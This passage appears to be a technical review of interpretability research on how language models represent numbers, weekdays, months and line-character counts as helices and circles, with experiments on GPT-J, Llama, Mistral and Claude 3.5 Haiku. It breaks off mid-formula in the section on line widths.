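Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well a line alone would work for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997) and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For answers below 100, this gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Even a line that fits this well is too imprecise for exact sums, which is probably why the circles are useful.

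### Circles in small networks

Researchers first found number circles in small networks that learned only modular addition. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, plotted the vectors a network learned for its input numbers. The vectors formed a circle in their first two principal components as the network began to solve sums outside its training set.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network computes. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs. It placed each number on five circles, each with its own angle w per step, and combined the two inputs with the angle-addition identities:

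cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The last layer scored each candidate answer c with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the circles. The cosine is 1 on every circle only when c is the right answer. Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and performance improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

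*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the Clock algorithm and found that some networks use the same circles differently, so circular number vectors don't determine the algorithm. These networks use the "Pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points and doubles the angle of the midpoint. On a period-10 circle, the midpoint between 6 (216 degrees) and 7 (252 degrees) lies at 234 degrees. Doubling gives 468 degrees, which is the same as 108, the position of 3. The method fails for opposite points such as 1 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre and has no angle. The right answer's score should therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are on the circle. In one network, a formula with this dependence explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

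Both networks needed several circles to correct each other's errors. The Pizza network got 33% of sums right with one circle left and 91% with three.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found similar components in models trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it was right 99.7% of the time, and then removed components according to their period. Removing the long-period components from the MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 36%. The errors were typically 10, 50 or 100, so the units digit was still right. Removing the short-period components from the attention outputs reduced accuracy to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6.

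These components came from pretraining. A small GPT-2 trained on addition from scratch reached 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when Zhou and colleagues started it with pretrained number embeddings and kept them fixed during training.

### The Clock algorithm in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models run the Clock algorithm on the helix. For a prompt ending in "a+b=", they describe these steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers:

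1. The early layers represent a and b as helices, each on its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b from them.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert the new helix into scores for the possible answers.

Take 36 + 57 in the period-10 plane. The 36 lies at 216 degrees, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and the 57 lies at 252 degrees, with coordinates (−0.31, −0.95). The identities give

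- cosine: (−0.81)(−0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.31
- sine: (−0.59)(−0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.95

The point (−0.31, 0.95) lies at 108 degrees, which is three steps of 36 degrees, so the units digit is 3. Going past a full turn discards the ten, so this step needs no separate rule for carrying. The rest of the answer has to come from the longer period and the line.

The next table applies the score cos(2π(93 − c)/T) to several candidates c, giving the four circles equal weight and leaving out the line.

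| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 92 or 94 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 91 or 95 | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 88 or 98 | 0.95 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| 83 or 103 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |

The strongest competing answers are off by exactly ten. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are also ten too low or ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers that were ten too low were no more common when the units digits required a carry. They attribute the errors to the readout.

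The circles also give 193 the same total as 93, because all four periods divide 100. Only the line or a longer period can distinguish the two. Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons in GPT-J whose effect on an answer's score varies with a period of 200 across the possible answers, and these neurons may separate 93 from 193.

### Fits, patching and what they leave out

GPT-J solved 80.5% of the 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B solved 98.0%. To fit the helix at a given layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activation vectors for a to 100 principal components and found the matrix C by linear regression. They then ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activation vector with the fitted vector for a. The table gives the resulting increase in GPT-J's score for the right answer to a + b, at the layer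 where each method did best. The principal-component and polynomial baselines have nine terms, like the helix.

| Task | Whole vector | Helix | Circles without the line | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
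| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole activation vector. The regression that fits the helix doesn't use the model's answers, so the result avoids the bias that inflates the effects of DAS directions. The helix still worked on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix's subspace harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. In the other two models, helices fitted to the first number also did better than most baselines.

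Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix for a + b at the last token, which must hold the sum. The helix has nine parameters, all determined by the sum. At some layers of GPT-J, it restored the right answer better than the first 27 principal components, whose coordinates can vary freely from prompt to prompt. Some of those components probably carry information that doesn't matter for the answer, but the result is still strong evidence that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix before it produces the answer.

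The helix does worse than principal components on division, multiplication and the equation task, so GPT-J's number vectors contain structure that the helix misses. The first principal component also jumps at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers are represented differently. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma 2 9B, need a further method to combine the digits.

The largest gap is in the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate the multiplications. The evidence is stronger for this step's input and output than for how the MLPs get from one to the other, and the Pizza algorithm shows that the same circles can be used to add in other ways. The a + b helix also fit Llama 3.1 8B less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark think its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings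 of the activation vector, may allow additional methods.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) fills in part of this gap by identifying 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP of Llama 3.1 8B that write to the subspace holding the sum. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow pointing at the correct angle on that group's circle. Llama also uses this mechanism for calendar questions. For ordinary addition, both readings in each neuron respond to both a and b, so the neurons don't simply multiply a cosine of a by a cosine of b.

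### Why different models learn similar numbers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at the same periods, 2, 5 and 10, in the number embeddings of transformers, other kinds of language model and older word-embedding methods. Even a list of how often each number occurs in a text collection has these peaks.

Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish a peak in the Fourier transform from a usable representation, which is one that lets a linear classifier read off the remainder of n after division by T, such as the units digit for T = 10. They proved that a peak is necessary for this but not sufficient. For example, a network could place the numbers on a line with a wide gap after every tenth one. The positions would have a clear pattern with period 10, but a linear classifier couldn't separate the units digits because each digit appears once in every block of ten.

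Fu and colleagues observed this in several networks of about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same ten billion tokens of text. They scored the classifiers from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The units-digit classifier scored 85 for a transformer but stayed at chance for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM had a larger peak. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

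They then altered what the transformer could learn from the text:

| Change to training | Score for the units digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number visible to any other number | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | chance |

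The peaks remained after every change, even the last, which kept only how often each number occurs overall. But the usable representation depends on which words and numbers occur near one another. Karkada and colleagues traced the ring of months to the same kind of statistics. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, mattered less in these runs. Muon outperformed AdamW for the transformer, 85.4 to 72.1, but AdamW was slightly better for another architecture.

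When networks were trained from scratch on addition alone, the results depended on tokenization. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into groups of three digits, so each token of the answer is the sum of two tokens, plus any carry, modulo 1,000. Networks trained with either of the two optimizers tested developed clear periods of 2, 5 and 10. With sums below 1,000, each number is a single token and nothing wraps around, so the task doesn't favour these periods. The outcome varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights. Networks trained with AdamW learned to solve unseen sums from one set of starting weights but not from another.

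The remainders that the networks learned also depended on the base of the numeral system. In base 15, they learned remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they learned none. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of two smaller numbers without a common factor.

These results weaken claims that rest only on Fourier peaks, but not the patching results for GPT-J, which measured how the fitted vectors affected the answer. They also suggest that four periods are too few for some models. In the embeddings of DeepSeek-V3, classifiers recovered remainders after division by 7 and 9 with scores of 84 and 92. Circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 can't produce either remainder, though Fu and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses these remainders for arithmetic.

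### One feature, or several circles and a line

Under the statistical definition of Engels and colleagues, whether the helix counts as a single feature seems to depend on how noisy the data is. In clean data, the position on the period-100 circle identifies each number from 0 to 99 and therefore fixes every other coordinate, so the circles are far from independent and the helix can look irreducible. If noise blurs that position to a range of ten numbers, all ten units digits are equally likely within the range. The period-10 circle then becomes independent of the period-100 circle, and the helix can look separable.

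In the group-theory sense of "irreducible", by contrast, each circle is its own piece, because adding one to every number rotates each circle separately and shifts the line. The components with periods 10, 5 and 2 are also harmonics of a single variable, the units digit, much like the harmonics of the curve block in InceptionV1, so one could treat them as one curve or as two circles and a parity direction.

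The way models use the components suggests that they are separate parts. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, removing long periods caused errors in the size of the answer, and removing short ones caused errors in the units digit. In Llama, the neuron groups that Feucht and colleagues identified write to orthogonal planes. When they switched off just the two parity neurons on month questions, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as expected if parity contributes separately. The line is less cleanly separated. In GPT-J, its direction overlaps with that of the period-100 sine, perhaps because the values of a and that sine have a correlation of about −0.78 over the range 0 to 99, which makes it hard for the regression to separate their contributions.

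The line may not be straight either. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear regression recovers the logarithm of a number from Mistral 7B almost perfectly in artificial prompts (R² above 0.998), but much less well in scientific papers (0.51). *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that logarithmic size explains 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between number representations, compared with 8% to 15% for the number of digits. It also describes a rival account by Levy and Geva, in which each digit has its own circle and overall size is not represented. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares a line, a circle, a helix and a torus (the product of two circles) as candidate shapes. A better fit alone wouldn't distinguish a sum of separate circles from a single curve through the same points, because both have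 the same formula.

A subspace intervention could distinguish between these accounts. Suppose a model is computing a sum of 93, and an experimenter replaces only the components of period 2, 5 and 10 at the last token with those from a sum of 49. If the short periods and the size are separate parts, the model should favour 89, the number ending in 9 that is closest to 93. If each digit has its own circle, it should answer 99, with the old tens digit and the new units digit. If the helix works only as a whole, the mixed vector corresponds to no number, and the model should not reliably give either answer. Feucht and colleagues steered Llama by setting several circles to the same target number, so their experiment can't distinguish these cases.

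## Weekday and month circles and the computation behind calendar questions

A calendar question is a sum whose answer wraps around. Six months after August is February, because 8 + 6 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. A network that places the months on a circle could answer by rotating August six steps, with no separate step to subtract 12. It could also add 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers and then work out which month 14 corresponds to. Engels and colleagues found that models use the circle, while Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B does ordinary addition. The two findings concern different stages of the computation and are mostly compatible.

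### The two tasks

Engels and colleagues wrote one prompt for each task:

- **Weekdays:** "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is"
- **Months:** "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is"

There are 49 weekday questions, one for each combination of a starting day and an interval of one to seven days. There are 144 month questions, one for each combination of a starting month and an interval of one to twelve months. An answer counted as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the possible days or months.

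| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 is near chance, and so are the two larger models when the same arithmetic is written in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡". Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers on months, 17 are one month too early. Mistral also got all seven questions about "seven days from" a given day wrong, although rotating a weekday circle by seven steps returns to the same day.

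### Writing a day onto the circle

At many layers, the activation vectors on the token for the starting day or month form a circle in their first two principal components. To test whether the models use this circle, Engels and colleagues trained a circular probe, which is a linear map from activation vectors to points on a circle. They reduced the vectors on that token to five principal components, to avoid overfitting, and then used least squares to find the 2 × 5 matrix P that brings PWx as close as possible to

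circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Here the rows of W are the five principal directions, x is the activation vector, and α is the number of the day. For months, 12 replaces 7. To change the day to α′, they replaced x with

x\* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average of x over all the prompts, and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a point in the plane back into five components. The new vector has the point for the new day inside the plane and the average everywhere else. The formula uses only the label of the new day and no activation vector from a run on that day, so the intervention cannot succeed by copying other information along with the day.

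They made every possible change of day or month, which came to 294 interventions per layer for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They compared the results with three baselines:

- copying the first five principal components from a run on the new day and leaving the rest unchanged
- copying the whole vector from that run
- replacing the whole vector with x̄

The measure was the average logit difference, which is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference is positive if the model still favours the original answer and negative if the intervention has worked. A difference of −2.58, for example, means the new answer is about 13 times as probable as the original (e^2.58 ≈ 13). Replacing the whole vector with x̄ should give a difference near zero, since it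 removes the day without supplying another.

In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the circular intervention worked almost as well as copying the whole vector, and usually better than copying five principal components. Its effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

Engels and colleagues also set activations to points in the plane that no input produces. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried radii from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with 100 angles at each radius, and recorded the model's answer at every point. The answer depended on the angle, which is good evidence that later layers use the two coordinates together. A model that used only one would have been unable to distinguish days that mirror each other, such as Tuesday and Sunday.

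### The plane from the sparse autoencoder

The probe was trained to find a circle on these prompts, so its circle may not be the same as those found by clustering autoencoder atoms. To check, Engels and colleagues took the weekday plane from the clustered atoms at layer 8 of Mistral, fitted a circle inside it, and repeated the intervention there and at neighbouring layers.

| Source of the plane | Logit difference at layer 8 | Logit difference at layer 6 |
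|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the task at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Autoencoder atoms at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the autoencoder's plane was somewhat less effective than the trained probe. With the same planes at layer 6, however, the probe's effect disappeared, and the result was roughly what averaging out the day altogether would give, while the autoencoder's plane still worked. Nearby layers should represent the day in similar ways, so a plane that works at both layers is more likely to be one the model uses. The difference in training data probably matters, since the probe was trained on 49 prompts and the autoencoder on over a billion tokens of text.

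### Between one day and the next

Engels and colleagues checked whether intermediate times fall between the seven points for the days of the week. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations into the plane of the unmodified day names. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version closer to the next. They concluded that Mistral can map intermediate times to the expected places on the circle, but they did not test whether the model uses those positions.

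*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that combine a clock time and a day. It found the same shifts, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle measured time continuously, a time close to midnight should lie almost halfway to the next day, more than 20 degrees away. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the day about as far.

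They then tested whether the angle affects the time the model predicts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the vector for the day halfway along the circle towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. They also moved the vector the same distance along the direction that separates late from early phrases, after removing that direction's component along the circle. This made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way the vector moved. Llama therefore represents the time of day, but mostly outside the weekday plane.

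Two other candidates for the space between days also failed. As prompts became less certain about which of two days they meant ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves"), the activations moved towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the days, rather than around the circle from one day to the other. In about 33,000 passages of web text ending in a weekday, the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

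The model also responds in steps to positions on the circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector for the day around the circle at layer 2, the later layers' response hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Their sensitivity to movement along the circle was 3.7 times as high between the days as at them in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Wurgaft and colleagues produced smooth transitions by steering along a weekday curve, but they steered the last token at layer 28, where few layers remain before the answer. On the same arithmetic questions, Gupta and colleagues found steps when they steered the token for the day at layer 2 and smooth changes when they steered the last token at layer 28.

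The time-of-day result is the strongest because the experiment includes both controls and an intervention. The sensitivity measurements are harder to interpret because, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that Llama uses the weekday circle as a continuous clock. The arrangement may still be meaningful, since the seven points are in calendar order. Continuous concepts such as colour might behave differently.

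### Ordinary addition at layer 18

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" for months, weekdays and hours, with intervals of up to two full cycles. They also asked it to add two numbers from 1 to 100. For each task, they used distributed alignment search on the last token to find subspaces for the starting point, the interval and the answer.

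In all four tasks, the effect of copying subspaces changed at the MLP of layer 18. Just before it, copying an eight-dimensional subspace from one month or weekday question to another changed the starting point or the interval as intended 93% to 99% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and copying a subspace for the answer worked 85% of the time for months and 98% for weekdays. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found a similar change in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the same month prompt as Engels and colleagues. Steering the starting month worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and steering the last token worked in the final third. These results show where in the network the question is turned into an answer, but not how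 the models compute that answer.

The evidence for ordinary addition comes from copying activations between tasks. Feucht and colleagues took the activation vector for "6+8=" at layer 18 and copied its component in the answer subspaces into a month question. If the model represents the month question as a sum, it should now answer February. This kind of copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, it did so about as often as the unmodified model answers correctly.

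They then copied in the opposite direction. Copying the component from "six months after August" into a plain sum should give 14. Copies from month questions gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and they never gave a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but the model answered 3 for one and 15 for the other. The two totals are the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the vector at layer 18 must contain more than a position on that circle. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copy produced the correct total (here 30) 63% of the time. Llama had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

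Distributed alignment search tends to exaggerate effects, but this is less of a concern here because Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on only one task, and nothing in that training rewarded the answer 14 to a question about August.

Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the total at every period up to 150. The probes worked well at periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the kind of Fourier features that models use for ordinary numbers. They then used these probes to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", with a total of 7, they set the circles to the angles for 6 and expected June. They used periods of 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays and added 20 and 50 for months. On average, the probability moved to the intended answers, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. Results varied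 a lot between questions, and steering mostly failed on "three months after January". The steering results support the copying experiments but are weaker evidence on their own.

Finally, they switched off the 28 addition neurons in the layer-18 MLP. The table gives the accuracy for intervals of up to one cycle.

| Condition | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 92% | 81% |
| All other neurons in the MLP set to zero | 90% | 78% |
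| The 28 neurons set to zero | 41% | 37% |
| Chance | 14% | 8% |

One of these neurons responds the same way to June and 06:00, so it treats both as the number 6. In the task about hours, unlike in plain sums, 17 of the 28 neurons use one of their two readings mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the interval, and multiply the two. But accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute.

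### Weak points in the case for addition

The evidence is least consistent for weekdays. Months have an agreed numbering, but a week can start on Sunday or Monday. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations between weekday questions and sums, the results fit only if Monday was 5. Steering worked most consistently with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The two numberings differ by three days, and the researchers chose both after seeing the results. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The damage from switching off the 28 neurons doesn't depend on the numbering, so it is better evidence that weekday questions use the same mechanism.

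Feucht and colleagues also cite questions that cross the end of the cycle as evidence for addition. If the model used rotation, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. But Llama answered every month question correctly when the month's number plus the interval was 12 or less, and only 55% when the total was higher. The higher totals include intervals of up to two years. For intervals of up to twelve months, their figures imply that the model got about two thirds of the questions with higher totals right. The gap is real but depends on the wording of the prompt. Using the prompt of Engels and colleagues and counting only month names, Haim and McNamee measured 95% accuracy for the same model. That means at most seven or eight wrong answers, so the model got at least 90% of the 78 questions that cross the end of the year right. The copying experiments are much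 stronger evidence for addition than this difference in accuracy.

### What the circles still explain

In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle appears at both ends of the computation but not in the middle. Feucht and colleagues found it on the token for the starting day or month across the layers. On the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already available from layer 18. Engels and colleagues had found a similar late circle in Mistral. At layer 25, most of the variation on the last token came from the starting day and the interval. After they subtracted what a regression could explain from each of those separately, the remainder formed a clear circle of answers. They suggested that late MLPs might produce it with trigonometry, as in the Clock or Pizza algorithms. In Llama, the same kind of circle appears after the sum is complete,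 so it may come from converting the number back into a day. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama, so their results don't show whether Mistral also adds in base 10.

The circle on the starting token thus represents the input, the day or month that the question names. Text statistics are enough to explain this circle, since Karkada and colleagues found the month ring in word embeddings that are not used to answer questions. The late circle represents the output. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that steering along it moves the answer through the days in order, and this circle may also explain why the second-best answer is often a neighbouring day.

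The 2024 experiment shows that the plane is sufficient, but it cannot show which record of the day the model normally uses, because averaging out the rest of the vector destroyed any other record. Engels and colleagues presented the experiment as evidence that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The first baseline, which copied five principal components and left the rest of the vector unchanged, suggests that other records matter. It also put the new day into the circle, because the circle lies within those five components, but it usually worked less well, probably because the rest of the vector still encoded the original day.

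Some of the 28 addition neurons respond with a period of five, which gives reason to suspect that the model represents the month in a second form besides the circle. A linear reading of the twelve-month plane is a single wave that peaks once a year, so no neuron can get a five-month period from that plane alone. Either earlier layers convert the circle into a number code, or that code exists alongside the circle in the part of the vector that Engels and colleagues averaged out. The circular intervention fits both possibilities, because after an intervention in early layers, many later layers could still do the conversion.

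Combining the two experiments could settle this. In Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher could write the point for August into the month plane on the starting token at an early layer, set the rest of that vector to its average, and then look at the last token after layer 18 in a question about six months later. If 14 appears there, later layers can use the circle as an input to the addition. If the answer is February but no 14 appears, Llama can answer calendar questions another way, and the circle could be part of it. Repeating the test without averaging would show whether the circle still determines the answer when the rest of the vector is left unchanged.

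## Counting characters on a curved line

The statistics of ordinary text are enough to arrange the names of the months in a ring. But no token stands for "the 42nd character of this line", so a model has to compute this number to use it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces such a count through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, from the lengths of single tokens to the output.

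### When to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In the main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The word "aluminum" and the space before it take nine more, so the line has to break. If the sentence describes element 50 instead, "tin" and its space take four, and the word fits.

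Gurnee and colleagues wrapped unbroken prose to line widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. They first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, but they did not know which quantities to look for. They made progress with an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influenced each other and the output. The graph suggested four quantities: the current count, the line width, the characters remaining and the length of the next word.

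### Adding up token lengths

A token's embedding, the vector it has before the first layer, already encodes its length. The average embeddings for each length from 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle, with an extra oscillation in a third dimension. Attention heads then add up the lengths. An attention head gives the earlier tokens weights that sum to one, computes a vector from each of those tokens, and outputs the weighted sum of the vectors.

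Gurnee and colleagues describe an idealised head that counts. It gives every token since the last newline the same small weight α and gives the rest of its attention to the newline. The newline contributes nothing, and each other token contributes a vector in one fixed direction whose length is the token's number of characters. The output then has the length

α · (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_j)

where n₁ to n_j are the token lengths. With α = 0.05, the 42 characters in the example give 2.1. This head can handle only 20 tokens, because the newline then has no attention left to give up, and its output is a point on a straight line.

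Haiku's heads are cruder, and each covers only part of the line. One head in the first layer attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it writes a vector that represents roughly 5 to 20 characters. After that, its output represents about 40 characters, adjusted down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long. Other heads make the same kind of estimate but switch at different points.

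The output of each of these heads lies almost on a straight line, but their sum is curved. Suppose one head's output grows during the first 20 characters and another's grows during the next 20, in a different direction. The sum moves along the first direction, then turns sharply to follow the second. With more heads and gradual transitions between them, the path becomes a smooth curve. The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads also use the first layer's estimate and refine it. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this account because attention heads affect the count about four times as much.

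### Why the line is curved

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after the early layers for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components hold 95% of the variation among these 150 averages. In the first three, the points form a twisted curve like a helix. The span dimension is therefore about six, while the intrinsic dimension is one, since the count alone locates a point on the curve. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but as with the number helices, a good linear fit doesn't show that the representation is a line.

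If the counts lay on a straight line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale activation vectors before each layer processes them, which removes most differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep all the counts well apart but use 150 dimensions. As with the weekdays, it would also lose their order, so a small error in the estimate would matter as much as a large one.

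The compromise is easiest to see if the counts form a closed loop, as in Gurnee and colleagues' simplified models. In this example, each count is a vector that combines positions on three circles. Over 150 characters, the position goes once around the first circle, twice around the second and three times around the third. The table gives the distances between counts after every vector is scaled to length one.

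| Arrangement | Dimensions | 1 apart | 5 apart | 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 1.18 |
| Three circles | 6 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.69 |
| Perpendicular directions | 150 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Four extra dimensions double the distance between nearby counts while preserving their order, but Haiku's count is still approximate. After the second layer, probes trained to predict the exact count had a root mean square error of about five characters.

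### Where the ripples come from

On a single circle, the cosine similarity between two counts falls steadily until they are half a turn apart. On three circles, the similarity is the average of three cosines. It falls to −0.44 for counts 30 apart, climbs back to about zero at 50, and falls again to −0.33 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rebound in Haiku's average activations, the probes, and the atoms of a sparse dictionary. They call it ringing, a term from signal processing. It appears as ripples in the curve in a three-dimensional plot.

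Their explanation starts from an ideal in which each count's vector is similar to its neighbours' vectors and perpendicular to all others. That takes as many dimensions as there are counts. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix with the largest eigenvalues. If the counts form a loop, these eigenvectors are sines and cosines, as Karkada and colleagues proved for the months. A sharp peak in similarity needs high frequencies, and without them the similarity overshoots on both sides of the peak. Fourier components explain at most 10% less variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components.

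A simulation that used no eigenvectors gave the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a rippled loop. In three dimensions the loop resembled the seam of a baseball, a shape that other researchers had found for colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century. Ripples are therefore likely whenever a model packs an ordered quantity into few dimensions, and alone they are weak evidence of what the model does with that quantity.

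### Ten atoms along the curve

The researchers first noticed the character count through a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million atoms respond smoothly to the position in the line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters. The atoms' ranges overlap, so two atoms are active for most counts. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. A reconstruction from the ten atoms alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each atom's direction.

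Gurnee and colleagues compare the atoms to the place cells of an animal running along a track. The range of counts each atom responds to widens as the count grows, and biological representations of number also become less precise for larger quantities. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only the shape of the responses, not how brains or models produce them.

Crosscoders of different sizes learned atoms with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence against the scaling problem that Michaud and colleagues described, in which a larger dictionary uses ever more atoms on one manifold. They did find some feature splitting, with three atoms that all cover roughly 20 to 45 characters. One responds at every line width, one responds more strongly on wide lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of the line.

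### Measuring the remaining space by rotation

Haiku stores the line width on the newline tokens, as a second curve. The current token holds the character count, so an attention head compares the two by computing a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. It attends most to tokens whose keys have large dot products with the query.

If both quantities were positions on a line, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, a count of 43 would give 2,150, and the score would keep rising past the end of the line. On a circle the head can rotate the count first. With an offset of ε characters, the score for count i and width k is

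cos(2π(i + ε − k)/150)

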